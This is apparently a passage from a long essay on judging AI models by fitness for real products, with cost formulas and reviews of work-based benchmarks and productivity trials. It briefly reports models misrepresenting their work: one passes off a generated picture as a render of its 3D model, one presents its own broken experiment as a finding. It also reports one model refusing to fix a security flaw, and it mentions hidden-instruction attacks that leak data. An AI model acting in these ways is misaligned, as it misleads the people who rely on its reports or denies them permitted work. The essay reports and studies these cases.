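For example, Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has published a test made up of long legal assignments, such as reviewing the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives results for models released up to November 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the graders' requirements, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 93.8%. But in each assignment, Muse Spark made an average of 1.68 false statements serious enough to mislead a reader, compared with 0.06 for Astra. A lawyer who checks every claim against the source documents might prefer Muse Spark, but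 a tenant with no way of checking needs Astra.

### What a team has to specify

A team that asks for "an accurate model" still has to decide most of its requirements. This table lists the requirements for a hypothetical product that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments.

| What to specify | Invented requirement |
|---|---|
| Task mix | 80% typed invoices, 15% scans, 5% handwritten |
| Accuracy | Payee, amount and account all correct |
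| Consistency | The same invoice gives the same result every time |
| Speed | Within an hour |
| Price | No more than 50 cents per invoice |
| Privacy | Bank details stay on the company's own computers |
| Checking by people | A reviewer spends $1 worth of time on each invoice |
| The alternative | A clerk who prepares payments by hand for $3 each |

The mix of tasks matters because an average can hide important failures. Weak Layer's *Humanitas ex machina* describes a hypothetical AI accountant that is 80% as good as a human one and 99% cheaper. It could be a good buy if the missing 20% is tact about the client's overspending, but not if it invents income.

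Consistency is separate from accuracy. A model that gets 80% of invoices right may fail on the same 20% every time, or it may fail on any invoice one time in five. The first pattern is easier to work around, because the team can send those invoices to a person. Princeton HAL's *Provider*, a dashboard of test results, scores consistency and accuracy separately. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the consistency score rose only from 0.72 to 0.76.

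Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in price and speed. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses a version of Harvey's assignments and counts one as complete only if the work meets every requirement. In November, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1%, taking 29 minutes and costing $10.55 per assignment. Muse Ember completed 25.0%, taking six minutes and costing 12 cents per assignment. Muse Spark Open also completed 25.0%, but it took almost four hours and cost $13.63 per assignment.

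Some requirements are pass or fail, and extra accuracy doesn't make up for failing them. Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025), in *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, point out that a model may need too much memory for a device or respond too slowly for a live conversation. Data rules also sometimes require a model to run on the company's own computers, which it may not be able to do.

The alternative belongs on the list because people make mistakes too, so a tool with a worrying error rate can still be an improvement. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* describes a study in which AI products answered legal research questions at least as accurately as lawyers.

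### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the method works for many products. The average net value of giving one task to a model is:

$$\text{net value} = pB - (1-p)(1-q)L - r - c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, *B* is the benefit of a right answer, and *q* is the share of errors that a person catches when checking the work. *L* is the loss from each error the person misses, *r* is the cost of checking, and *c* is the cost of running the model. An error does damage only if the model makes it, with chance 1 − *p*, and the checker misses it, with chance 1 − *q*. The team pays *r* and *c* on every task, whether the answer is right or wrong.

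Setting the net value to zero gives the accuracy at which the product breaks even:

$$p^{*} = \frac{(1-q)L + r + c}{(1-q)L + B}$$

Suppose a right answer is worth $10, the checker catches 80% of errors, checking costs $1, and running the model costs 50 cents. For the invoice product, a missed error means a wrong payment that costs $200 to sort out, so break-even accuracy is 41.5 ÷ 50, or 83%. A second product prepares customs declarations, where a missed error brings a fine of $2,000. With everything else the same, break-even accuracy rises to 401.5 ÷ 410, or about 98%.

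A model that is right 90% of the time therefore earns $3.50 per invoice on average but loses $32.50 per customs declaration, so it is fit for the invoice product but not for the customs one.

The customs company could avoid waiting for a better model by having a specialist check each declaration for $4 and catch 99% of the errors. Break-even accuracy would then fall to about 82%, and the company would earn $2.50 per declaration with the same 90% accurate model.

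The model could also decline some tasks. Suppose it declines the 20% of declarations it is least sure of, at no extra cost, and gets 99% of the rest right. With the original $1 check on each declaration it completes, it earns about $3.40 per declaration, averaged over all of them. The same 90% model could achieve this if it would have got just over half of the declined declarations right.

Breaking even isn't enough if the existing method does better. Suppose the clerk who charges $3 gets 97% of invoices right, and the same person checks the clerk's work. The clerk's net value is $4.50 per invoice, a dollar more than the model's. The model would need 92% accuracy to match the clerk, although it breaks even at 83%.

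The loss *L* is usually the hardest number to estimate, because rare disasters can account for most of it. If one missed error in a thousand costs $1 million, that alone adds $1,000 to the average loss. The catch rate *q* can also change after launch. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct invoices in a row may not read the next one carefully.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes a similar calculation that puts a dollar price on mistakes, delay and declined questions. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason before they answer offered a better trade-off than models that don't once a mistake cost more than one cent. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that a business automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available, since errors probably cost far more than running the model. In the customs example, one extra percentage point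 of accuracy is worth $4.10 per declaration, which would pay for a much more expensive model.

### Errors over many steps

Goldfeder and colleagues' point that small error rates add up over many steps also applies to products. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

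The 36% figure is too low if the model repairs some of its mistakes, or if its mistakes come in clusters.

If an agent that gets 95% of steps right also notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate rises to 99% per step. It then completes about 82% of 20-step tasks instead of about 36%. But it can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. In an example from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered after a request to one of its tools failed. Failures like that are often easy to spot because the software reports an error. If a model copies last year's revenue instead of this year's, nothing looks wrong, and every later calculation uses the wrong figure.

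Mistakes can also cluster. Harvey's test has more than 1,200 assignments and 75,000 requirements, or about 62 requirements per assignment. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of requirements. If its failures were independent, it would meet every requirement in about 10% of assignments, because 0.963⁶² is about 0.10. Vals AI found that it did so in 27%. Clustering would explain the gap, since a model that misreads one contract can fail several requirements in the same document and none in the others. Another possible explanation is that the private assignments in that test have fewer requirements than average.

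### From "creating gods" to building products

The case for judging models by products became prominent in August 2024. In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, now on their site Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that developers had underestimated the gap between an impressive demonstration and a reliable product. They attributed this mistake partly to ChatGPT's success. People found so many unexpected uses for it that companies thought they no longer had to work out what customers wanted. Some built models and neglected products, while others added AI to every product they had.

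Narayanan and Kapoor listed five obstacles: cost, reliability, privacy, safety and security, and the user interface.

They expected cost to stay important even as prices fell, because a cheaper model can try a task more times for the same money. If each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.9%. But someone or something then has to recognise a successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for legal advice.

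In the 18 months before the essay, prices for models of equal ability had fallen by a factor of more than 100. But agents now process so much text that a single task can still be expensive. In the November test by Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $25.46 per legal assignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish being able to do a task from doing it reliably. A model that succeeds 90% of the time is capable of the task, but the methods that got it to 90% probably won't get it to 100%. Some products, such as weather forecasts and fraud detection, can be useful without being perfect, as long as they are better than what came before. But people expect consumer software to work every time, and few would keep using a travel assistant that booked the wrong city on one trip in ten.

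The other obstacles concern the product around the model. An assistant needs access to personal data to be useful, which creates a privacy problem. Attackers can make it leak that data by hiding instructions in text it reads. The interface has to let people step in before a serious mistake without constantly interrupting them. In the formula, a good interface raises *q* and lowers *r*, so a designer can make a product viable without changing the model.

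The five obstacles are a useful checklist, but to decide how reliable and how cheap its product has to be, a team also needs to know how serious an error would be and what the alternative to the product is.

### Are better models better?

In *Are better models better?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asks how anyone could tell whether a new model is an improvement for their own work. He separates tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as generating an image, from tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, such as giving a number from a census.

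Evans also distinguishes mistakes the user can see from hidden ones. Someone who asks for a draft email can spot a bad sentence and fix it. He thinks this is why software and marketing were the first fields where generative AI clearly succeeded. Programmers can test code, and marketers know their own products.

Evans's example of a hidden mistake comes from asking ChatGPT, using the GPT-4o model, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982, but ChatGPT gave a wrong answer. Its answers were still wrong after he pointed it to the source, gave it the document and explained where to look in it.

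GPT-4o is now old, and a current model might well read the table correctly. But Evans's main complaint was that he couldn't tell whether an answer was right without looking up the figure himself. If the benefit of a right answer is the work it saves, and checking takes just as much work, then *r* equals *B*, and the net value is negative even for a model that is always right.

A better model helps in such cases once people trust it enough to stop checking. In the invoice example, dropping the check saves $1 per invoice but lets through the 80% of errors that the reviewer would have caught, which adds an average of $160 for every error the model makes. Dropping the check therefore saves money overall only if the model gets fewer than one invoice in 160 wrong, an accuracy above about 99.4%. Below that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy saves 50 cents per invoice. Above it, the team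 can also save the cost of the reviewer.

Evans found one other way round the problem when he tried his question on Claude, which declined to answer because it would probably make something up. He suggests that although models are bad at detecting whether they are wrong, they are good at estimating whether they are likely to be. This ability made the customs product above workable.

A model that is better in general may be no better at a particular job. Vals AI found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 10.4% of Harvey's assignments, the larger Opus 5.5 completed 9.2%, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, completed 5.0%. There were only 120 assignments, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But a law firm that picked Fable 5.2 for its reputation would have had no evidence that the model was better at this work.

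### Model-market fit

Nicolas Bustamante applies a similar idea to whole markets. He uses "model-market fit" for the point at which models can do the core task that a market wants done. Before that point, on his account, even a well-designed product won't sell. After it, demand grows quickly. (Balfour, in *The Four Fits*, uses almost the same phrase for something else, because "model" there means a business model.)

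Bustamante thought that law, for example, had reached this point and that finance had not. He cited a top score of about 87% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning questions, and a much lower score on a test of financial analysis. He founded Doctrine, a legal information company, and Fintool, which makes AI for financial research. He knows both markets well, but he has a commercial interest in how customers and investors see them.

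The legal score has hardly changed. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October with 88.6%. The big improvement came earlier, when the score rose from 64.4% for GPT-3.5 to 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the idea that the legal market opened when models passed some threshold.

But LegalBench is much like an exam, and the best model completes only about a quarter of Harvey's longer assignments. Models have reached model-market fit if the core task is answering legal questions, but not if it is producing finished legal work. Harvey evidently found customers anyway, since LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that its valuation had reached $11 billion. One likely reason is that lawyers already review drafts, including those of junior colleagues, so a draft that meets 96% of the requirements can save them time.

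The finance scores are harder to compare because the test keeps changing. In 2025, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 came first with 48.3%, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer. After Vals AI revised the questions and the harness, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.4% in May 2026. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) then introduced harder questions, and in June the top score was 57.9%.

That average covers very different kinds of work. The best models scored above 70% on summarising company reports and comparing results with forecasts, but no higher than 23% on building financial models. Some financial products were therefore much closer to viable than others, and a single verdict on finance would mislead a founder. Every model scored below 46% overall under the test's stricter rule, which gives credit only for perfect answers.

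Newer models may have changed this. On Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4, a financial company called Kepler says the model matched more than 99% of the figures in valuations and financial statements that its analysts had built. This is a customer's endorsement on the seller's page, and the percentage is for individual figures, not whole documents. At 99%, a valuation with 200 figures would contain about two mistakes, and whether that is acceptable depends on which figures are wrong.

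Model-market fit is useful as a warning that good design can't make up for a model that fails at the product's main job. But the required accuracy depends on more than the market. In the customs example, changing who checks the work can lower it from 98% to 82%.

### Writing an evaluation from real cases

Public tests rarely match a product's tasks, so many teams write their own. In *Minimum Viable Benchmark*, Atharva Raykar gives an example from law. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on LegalBench but 39th on CaseLaw, a test that looks more like everyday legal work. It also did worse on CaseLaw than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raykar thinks CaseLaw may have flaws too. He advises looking at the questions in a public test, not just the scores, and then building a private one.

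Raykar's method needs only a spreadsheet and a few hours. The team for the invoice product would put real invoices in one column and the model's output in the next. People who know the work would write comments in the last column, in plain language, about what went right and wrong. Raykar advises against choosing metrics at this stage, because the comments show what is worth measuring. The team might find that nearly every serious mistake involves a credit note, a document that records a refund but looks like an invoice.

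Reading the cases can also reveal faults outside the model. Candelon and colleagues describe a company that tested a chatbot for personnel questions and traced many of its errors to faulty updates in the company's own data. They recommend testing many variations of each request, since a small change in wording can change the answer, and trying to trick the system as an attacker would. They also recommend continuing to test after launch. Three of the four authors have worked for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on decisions like these.

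The team can use the same exercise to estimate the values in the formula. The share of correct answers gives *p*, if the sample has the same mix of easy and hard cases as the real work. The time each review takes and the reviewer's pay give *r*. To estimate *q*, the team can put known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer finds.

A small sample is enough to detect a large difference between models. About 60 cases for each model will usually distinguish one that is 90% accurate from one that is 70% accurate. To distinguish 90% from 92%, a team would need about 3,200 cases for each, or somewhat fewer if both models do the same cases. Raykar likewise says that most changes have large effects early on, so a team can start with a small sample and add cases later.

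A team can rerun its test cases whenever a new model comes out. In Raykar's own test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse than GPT-5 at checking whether software did what its users had asked for, and Claude Opus 4.5 was an improvement. He had seen no sign of this in public scores.

Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, does something similar for its community by scoring each model on 63 runs of Rails programming tasks and publishing the cost. In August, Claude Opus 5 passed 58, GLM 5.3 passed 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 45. Gemini's runs cost $17.85 in total, and it refused to fix one security flaw because of how the bug report was worded. A programmer who works on security would want to know about that refusal, which isn't visible from the pass rate alone. The project also began reporting more subjective impressions of how the models work.

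Many teams use a second model to grade the answers because human grading is slow and expensive. They then have to check the grader too. One method Raykar recommends is to have people grade a sample and measure how often the model's grades match theirs.

### Objections to product fitness

"Fit for products" is as vague as "AGI" until someone sets the requirements. Its advantage is that the people who need an answer can set them. For example, a hospital and its supplier can agree on what a scheduling tool must do, even if nobody else accepts their definition.

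They can also abuse that freedom. A seller of legal software could report that Gemini 4 Argon meets 96% of requirements, a rival could report that it fails to complete 73% of assignments, and both would be right. A buyer can guard against this by writing down the requirements, including how much of a task the model has to complete, before seeing any results.

A second objection is that product fitness favours people who can pay. A company usually sets *B* to what a customer will spend, so a tutoring tool for poor families looks less valuable than one for rich families, even if the children learn more from it. The formula also allows a charity or a government to base *B* on how much children learn, or to include losses to people who never use the product, but a company has less reason to do so.

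Free products don't fully answer this objection. In a 2026 passage on Willison's weblog, Evans says that 90% or more of OpenAI's users don't pay. He thinks OpenAI advertises partly to cover the cost of serving them, and also to offer them its best models. Advertising does bring good models to people who would never buy them, but the company then earns money from attention, so a long conversation may be worth more to it than a quick, correct answer.

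Fitness tests also can't judge products that nobody has imagined. No list of requirements written in 2021 would have covered the uses people found for ChatGPT. Evans compares early generative AI to the Apple II, a personal computer that was far less dependable than a mainframe. A bank that tested it as a mainframe would have been right to reject it, but would have learned nothing about what personal computers were good for. This limit is a good reason for some researchers to pursue general ability without a product in mind, but it matters less to a company that already knows what it wants to sell.

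Finally, the thresholds rise as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests designed to challenge models for years last only months. A team can write harder test cases, but its product also has to compete with others built on the same models. If a rival's invoice tool earns its users $6 per invoice, the team's tool needs 95% accuracy to match it, up from the 92% needed to match the clerk, although the invoices haven't changed.

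Thresholds can also fall as users become willing to put up with more. Evans recalls a Motorola executive complaining in 2005 that people blamed themselves when they dropped an iPod, but blamed the manufacturer when they dropped a phone with the same fragile disk. A few years later, millions of people were buying iPhones even though they broke when dropped and needed charging every day, because iPhones could do things that older phones couldn't.

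## Testing models on paid work

A team that has collected real invoices can test models on them. A firm that has only begun to think about AI has no such collection, and a labour ministry can't write a private test for every occupation. Both are likely to use public tests built from paid work. Several such tests appeared in 2025 and 2026.

The usefulness of a test based on paid work depends on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well the test measures what its makers say it measures. External validity is how well its results hold for tasks, people and conditions outside the test.

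The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of freelance projects, shows how construct validity can fail. It is meant to measure how often an AI's work would satisfy a paying client. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from that model. The picture could fool a judge who looked at nothing else. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge, which its developers had tuned to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The AI judge was bad at operating design software, so it couldn't inspect the files as a client would, and using it would have made the test reward work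 that only looked finished.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has doubtful external validity. OpenAI published some of its tasks, and Mercor, a company that sells data for training and testing AI, has extended the test with private tasks of its own. Five models scored 78.6% to 86.0% on the public test but 57.8% to 65.3% on Mercor's version. Mercor's tasks may be harder, and the company profits if customers distrust public tests. But extra difficulty doesn't easily explain why Claude Fable 5 came last of the five on the public test and first on the private one.

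### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, chosen from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. The usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

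By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of comparisons with professionals' work and tied 14%, for a total score of 74%. With the same share of ties, a model whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' would have scored 57%. The experts therefore usually preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work, but the score doesn't measure how much of that work was fit to use, because the better of two price quotes can still contain a costly mistake.

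The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the platform Upwork. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, a job that took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular set of instruments. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

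In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals in just under half of the comparisons on GDPval, while the best agent on the RLI succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the two tests for the research organisation Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

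The scoring rules can't explain much of this gap, since both tests count a tie with the human as a success. The length of the projects doesn't seem to explain it either. Projects took people an average of 29 hours on the RLI and seven on GDPval, but when the Center for AI Safety later sorted RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, models did no worse on the long ones.

The harness was part of the reason, because agents in the original RLI tests had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers extended the time limit and installed more programs. The main explanation is therefore the kind of work. GDPval mostly requires research and writing. The RLI includes only projects that people can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, design and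 music, which models were much worse at.

Models have since improved on both tests. The best models are close to the ceiling on GDPval, and OpenAI left it out of the results tables it published with GPT-6 Astra in September. On the RLI, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects, in mid-2026, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results predate Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

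Better models account for only part of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8%. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the project reached its spending cap. The Center for AI Safety set that cap at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

Those caps allow a rough comparison with the freelancers, whom clients had paid about $600 per project on average. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), and someone would have had to inspect more than six deliverables to find it. The true cost could be much lower, since many projects probably stayed under the cap and a sensible client would use the model only for the kinds of project it does well. Even so, a model with a record score on this test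 can be a bad purchase for the average project in it.

The tasks in both tests are also tidier than work usually is. Brand and Burnham point out that the model gets all its instructions and the files it needs at once, and hands in a single result. It can't ask the client to clarify a word like "modern". APEX-Agents, another test by Mercor, adds irrelevant files to its tasks in banking, consulting and law, and the top score in February was 30%. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models scored near-perfectly on such tests, workers would spend more time delegating and checking, but whole jobs wouldn't disappear.

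### Tests that a program can grade

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so some newer tests use tasks that a program can mark.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, only about a tenth of them public. The tasks are based on projects collected from more than 250 experts, and many of the projects had taken days or weeks of professional work. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a program compares its output with the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score any points. For instance, an agent writing instructions for a cutting machine scores zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest of its work is.

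Automatic grading limits what the test can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no right answer to compare the result with, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Much paid work begins with a vague request like the first, so a high score on the test is weak evidence of how well a model would do that work.

In June 2026, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, earned full marks on 24.0% of the tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. About three-quarters of the failures by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so a faster or more careful version of the same agent might not have done much better.

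Cost was a poor predictor of success. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks for a total of about $2,400 across the three difficulty groups. The coding product Cursor, with its own Composer 2.5 model, passed 20.4% for $87.

In September, OpenAI gave Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam as 59.3%. That figure probably includes partial credit, so it doesn't show that full passes had more than doubled since June, and Astra probably completes far fewer than 59.3% of the tasks. OpenAI's table also gives Fable 5 a score of 48.7%, although Sun and colleagues had found that it passed only 22.0% of tasks. Fable 5's average mark in June, with partial credit, was roughly 40%, which is closer to OpenAI's figure.

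*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests models on office routines in which an employee reads an email, finds the customer's record, checks the company's policy, and updates a calendar and a database. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software for automating such routines. *AssetForge* (2026), which uses the benchmark to evaluate a training method, describes 600 public tasks, with 100 each from finance, personnel, marketing, operations, sales and support. The agent has to work out how to send requests to each application, gets at most 50 turns, and receives no partial credit. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the tasks involve 47 tools.

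Only the final state of the data is graded. If the agent updates the right record but invites the wrong person to the meeting, it fails. The best models scored below 10% in April, and Astra reached 41.4% in September, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4%. That is rapid progress, but a company that let Astra run these routines unchecked would find errors in more than half of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the break-even accuracy for each routine.

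OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer through its screen, as a person does. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), its tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most involve at least two applications or services. Over that many steps, even rare mistakes add up unless the agent corrects them.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, with partial credit, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The shorter time matters as much to a product as the higher score. Few users would watch an agent work for 40 minutes, though they might leave it alone for that long.

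| Test | Tasks | Scoring | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Experts compare the work with a professional's; wins and ties count | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People judge whether a client would accept the work | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks in 55 fields | Mostly programs, which compare the work with an expert's | 59.3% (Astra, September 2026), probably with partial credit |
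| AutomationBench | 600 public office routines | A program checks the final data; all or nothing | 41.4% (Astra, September 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long tasks on a computer's screen | Partial credit | 72.6% (Astra, September 2026, offline tasks) |

People also disagree about which jobs belong in such a test. Sun and colleagues count it as a strength that their test covers all 55 fields on their list, while GDPval covers 16 and the RLI 14, but they wrote the list, so their own test was bound to cover it well. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think wide coverage is a mistake because many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their test of 206 tasks omits government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. That is a reasonable way to follow the most expensive models, but a town council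 would learn little from the results because the test leaves out government work.

### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested models more directly by giving them its own employees' work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), it argued that benchmarks, including GDPval, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do a job. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried models on his own tasks at the time, and they failed all of them.

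A larger test followed in October, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Epoch marked the results against the same requirements it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of those requirements.

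Hong and colleagues count 65% as failure, because a manager would have rejected or returned all of that work. The missing 35% may also be the hard part. When asked to run a small experiment on other models, Astra limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only Astra's summary would have been misled, and would have needed to know how to design the experiment themselves to discover the mistake.

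In November, Epoch added newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models she tested still fell short of the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were then the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of general capability.

The test has little external validity for a hospital or a building firm because its eleven tasks all come from one research organisation, Epoch. This matters little to Epoch, which wants to know about its own tasks. The results may also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the average score can stay low while models take over more of the work.

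### Doing the task, saving time, making money

All the tests above measure what a model can do, not whether a product built on it saves time or whether the firm using it earns more. People often confuse these three claims. To find out whether a product saves time, researchers have to observe people working with and without it.

In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects that they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI tools. When AI was allowed, most of the programmers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

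METR also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects without help. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests about 38% of the time, but none of the work that METR reviewed was ready to use. The work lacked things like documentation and proper tests, which the projects' maintainers require but automatic grading doesn't check. A model can therefore look capable on a benchmark and still leave an expert with a lot to fix.

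The models in that trial are now very old, and METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests the opposite result. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the trial likely missed the tasks on which AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. This reluctance is also making such trials hard to run.

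Workers in other occupations gained from AI earlier, with weaker models. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant, which suggested replies, resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little. METR's programmers were experts on their own projects, which may be one reason early AI tools slowed them down. The software company didn't choose at random who got the assistant first, so the study's evidence is a little weaker than a randomised trial's.

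Saving time doesn't guarantee that a firm earns more. If an AI assistant halves the time for a task that takes up a tenth of a 40-hour week, it frees two hours, and the firm gains only if the employee uses them for something valuable or the firm can pay for fewer hours. A law firm that charges by the hour may lose income. And if all the firms in a market buy the same tool, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

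Few trials measure income directly. Otis, Clarke and colleagues did so in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a random half access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well earned roughly 15% to 20% more with it, while those who had been struggling earned roughly 8% to 10% less. (The figures vary between versions of the paper.) The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. For many of them GPT-4 was not a good product, even though it could write business advice that expert judges might have rated highly.

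### Users or benchmarks

In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue for treating evaluation as product testing, and results like these support their case. They compare it with user experience research, in which designers choose a method to suit the product's stage. Early on, people should try to break the system to find out how it fails. Benchmarks are more useful later, once the team knows what it needs to measure. The team should keep testing while real people use the product, at a level of risk it has agreed to accept.

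Their examples are not very strong. They mention that GPT-5 couldn't draw an accurate map of the United States, and that the coding agent Devin had good benchmark results but disappointed people who tried it. Both systems are out of date, and one bad map doesn't show that a test of something other than map drawing is wrong. The two authors also have an interest in the matter, since they disclose that Chowdhury founded a company that is building infrastructure for such evaluations.

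In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow good suggestions. GPT-4o and the other models tested are old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a test that gives a model a complete description can't show whether they do.

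People usually reply that testing with users costs too much to do for every model and product. Suppose a company compares six models and, for each one, pays 30 people $50 each to try it for an hour. The company spends $9,000, and the results apply to one product with one set of instructions. A public benchmark costs the buyer nothing and tests every model on the same tasks. If models that do well in general also tend to do well at particular jobs, a public benchmark may be good enough.

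There is good evidence that benchmark scores can predict how well models do as agents. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. A single underlying factor accounted for roughly 80% of the variation, and a few such factors were enough to predict the models' performance as agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) mentions a newer method, PACE, that also predicts agents' scores from cheap tests in which the model doesn't have to act.

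These correlations are most useful for ruling out weak models. Ruan and colleagues' sample ranged from very weak to very strong models, but a buyer usually chooses among the best few, which have similar general ability. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill much better among pupils at a school than among players on a professional team. The scores that OpenAI published in September illustrate the difficulty. The general index used here is from Artificial Analysis and combines many tests.

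| Model | General index | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 17.4% | 48.7% |
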